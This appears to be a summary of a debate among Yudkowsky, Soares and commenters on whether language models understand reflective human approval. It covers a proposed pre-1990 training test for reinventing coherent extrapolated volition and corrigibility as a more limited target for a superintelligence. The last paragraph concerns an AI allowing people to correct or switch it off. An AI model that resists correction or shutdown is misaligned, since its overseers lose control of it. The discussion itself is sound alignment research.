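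A language model has the concept of reflective approval, since people often write about what they would have wanted had they known better. Someone can ask it what people would think of a plan after learning all the facts. This weakens Yudkowsky's claim that an AI would never think about the question. However, one commenter doubted that the answer would mean much. Nobody has had their intelligence greatly increased, so a model describing what wiser people would want is extending the word "wiser" to cases that have never existed, which is the same problem that began the dispute over smiles.

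Soares proposed a test of whether a model can do this kind of thinking for itself. Developers would train it only on text from before about 1990, then ask it what superintelligent machines should do. The model would pass if it came up with something like Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", the proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Soares did not expect the models of the next few years to pass. He thought even a model that did could be a poor guide, because small errors in its understanding of how people reason could lead to very different conclusions after long reflection.

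For this reason Yudkowsky would rather not have a superintelligence act on a language model's picture of human morality. He would aim first for more limited goals, such as having little impact on the world or being "corrigible", which means letting people correct the AI or switch it off. He added that people do not have these goals themselves, so the training data do not contain them. A commenter replied that people write about them often enough, and that most of corrigibility is an elaboration of "keep doing what these people say". That makes the concept easy to explain but leaves open who counts as "these people" and what counts as saying something.
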